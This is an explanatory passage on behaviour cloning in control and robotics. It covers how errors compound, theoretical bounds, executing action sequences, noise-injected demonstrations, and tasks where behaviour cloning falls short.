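With no action, p and q shrink towards zero in both systems. The demonstrator in system 1 plays u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p, while the one in system 2 plays u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. Every demonstration on this part of the task starts with p = 0, so both demonstrators play u = −0.6q and v = 0, which keeps p at 0 and shrinks q to a fifth of its size at each step. The learner therefore cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in.

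A smooth clone learns u = ap − 0.6q, but the data don't determine a. If a small error elsewhere in the task leaves p at 0.001, each later step multiplies the size of p by the factor in the table.

| The clone's value of a | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (demonstrator 1's) | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 (demonstrator 2's) | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | 1.15 |

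Even with the best compromise, p passes 1 after 50 steps. Ignoring p does not help in system 1, because copying the demonstrator's response to q cancels the interaction between p and q that would otherwise limit p. A clone that did nothing would be safe, but it would not be imitating the demonstrator.

The general theorem concerns learners that return "simple" policies. Such a policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to about ε by collecting more demonstrations. For any method that returns simple policies, at least one task in the family still produces an error of

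1.05ᵀ × ε

when the policy runs for T steps, up to constants and a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the system does not settle down by itself, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and then no kind of policy avoids it, provided that the state has enough dimensions.

The theorem also applies to offline reinforcement learning and to inverse reinforcement learning without interaction, because it makes no assumption about how the learner uses the recordings. It therefore doesn't support training a discriminator on a fixed dataset. But if the learner in the example could interact with its environment, a single step with p away from zero would reveal which system it was in.

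These are worst cases, and BC does better on many real tasks. In Spencer and colleagues' experiments on Walker2D, BC came within 3% of the demonstrator's performance over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. That would hardly be possible if its errors had grown by 5% at every step.

### Why the favourable bound under log loss still stands

Foster and colleagues' bound under log loss relies on the clone and the demonstrator being unlikely to disagree at any point in an episode. More demonstrations can make disagreement this unlikely if the actions are discrete, such as left and right.

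Torque varies continuously, so a clone that applies 0.3001 when the demonstrator applies 0.3000 counts as disagreeing. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of learning an unknown function from n exact samples, where the function's slope never exceeds 1. A learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, yet in the worst case it will almost never give exactly the right value at a new point. The probability of disagreement then stays at 1 however large n becomes, and the bound guarantees only that the clone's loss is no greater than the maximum possible.

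Both theorems are therefore correct, but the favourable one relies on a condition that can fail when actions are continuous. Rounding each torque to one of a few hundred values would restore exact agreement, but it would also introduce a small error, which could grow exponentially too in a task like the example.

### Committing to several actions at once

The clone in the example does harm because it reacts wrongly to p at every step, so it does less harm if it reacts less often. If it has learned demonstrator 1's response but is in system 2, reacting at every step makes p grow by a factor of 2.3 each time. If it instead plans 20 actions at once, the last 19 are zero, because in system 1 the first correction would remove the error entirely. In system 2 that correction makes p worse, but the system then settles by itself, and after 20 steps p is about 35% of its original size. Ten actions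 would be slightly too few, leaving p about 2% larger than it began.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system settles down by itself and the clone executes long enough sequences of actions, its error when it runs is at most a constant multiple of its error on the recordings, however long the episode. The required sequence length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The guarantee does not cover predicting a long sequence and executing only its first action.

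Many robot arms meet the stability condition because their policies output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and holds it. A policy that sets the torques of a balancing robot has no such controller to stabilise it, so executing long action sequences without feedback could make the robot fall.

A policy with the right kind of randomness can also stop p from growing. Suppose the clone tosses a coin at each step and uses demonstrator 1's response on heads and demonstrator 2's on tails. Each toss has an even chance of being right, and one right response sets p to zero for good. After ten steps, the chance that p is still growing is 1 in 1,024, although in that case it has grown about 4,000-fold. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that diffusion policies may benefit from this sort of randomness even when the demonstrator always acts the same way. In their simulation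 of a hard task, a diffusion policy did better than BC with squared error, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Purely random actions did better than all the learned policies, which shows how artificial the task is.

Stability may explain only part of the benefit of executing several actions at a time on realistic data. Park and Levine tested a policy that chose a new action at every step but based it on an observation from zero to nine steps earlier, picked at random. It succeeded far more often than an ordinary one-action policy, though less often than one that executed 25 actions at a time. Because it chose an action at every step, its errors had as many chances to compound as the ordinary policy's.

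They also changed the scripted demonstrator to replan at every step, so its actions no longer depended on earlier intentions. The gap between one-action and 25-action policies shrank but did not close. Adding memory did not solve the problem either. Policies that received the previous 24 states fitted the demonstrations better but sometimes succeeded less often, whereas robomimic's recurrent policy had benefited from memory on most tasks.

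### Collecting noisier demonstrations

When the system does not settle by itself, the recordings have to change. In the example, if a nudge moved p to 0.1 while q was 0, demonstrator 1 would respond with u = −0.14 and demonstrator 2 with u = 0.09. The clone could learn how to respond to p from one such moment in the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough and the demonstrator can recover from disturbances, plain BC avoids the exponential growth. For a given error on the recordings, its error grows only in proportion to the episode length.

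Zhang and colleagues produce this spread with a simpler form of DART's noise injection. The noise has a fixed size, is equal in every direction, and can be set without first training a clone. They also keep some demonstrations free of noise. Noise pushes the average path slightly away from the demonstrator's normal one, so a clone trained only on demonstrations with injected noise can keep a small error that more of the same data will not remove.

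On HalfCheetah, large enough noise improved BC significantly, and it matched methods that collect data in several rounds. On Humanoid, both DART and DAgger could do worse than simple noise, although the published curves omit error bars. Laskey and colleagues found in 2017 that fixed noise worked poorly compared with DART. The noise level and the share of undisturbed recordings may explain the disagreement, since both affect how much the noise helps.

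These results also matter for SAILOR's comparison. Jain and colleagues' extra demonstrations were more recordings of people doing the task, which may seldom show recovery from the kinds of mistakes the clone makes. The same number of deliberately disturbed demonstrations might have helped BC more, without adding any practice steps.

### Tasks that behaviour cloning cannot take on

BC cannot learn from recordings without actions, such as a video of a person opening a drawer. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this kind of learning implicit imitation and count its rise among the field's most significant recent trends. An adversarial method can learn from such recordings by giving the discriminator only pairs of successive states. BC needs another source of actions, such as an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. BC then learns the model's mistakes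 along with the demonstrator's behaviour.

Behaviour cloning also loses when the reward itself is needed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn why the demonstrator acts as it does, whereas other imitation methods learn how it acts. The learned reward can help people interpret behaviour, or train a new policy after the robot or its surroundings have changed, as AIRL's reward did for the Ant with two disabled legs. Behaviour cloning would require new demonstrations after such a change.
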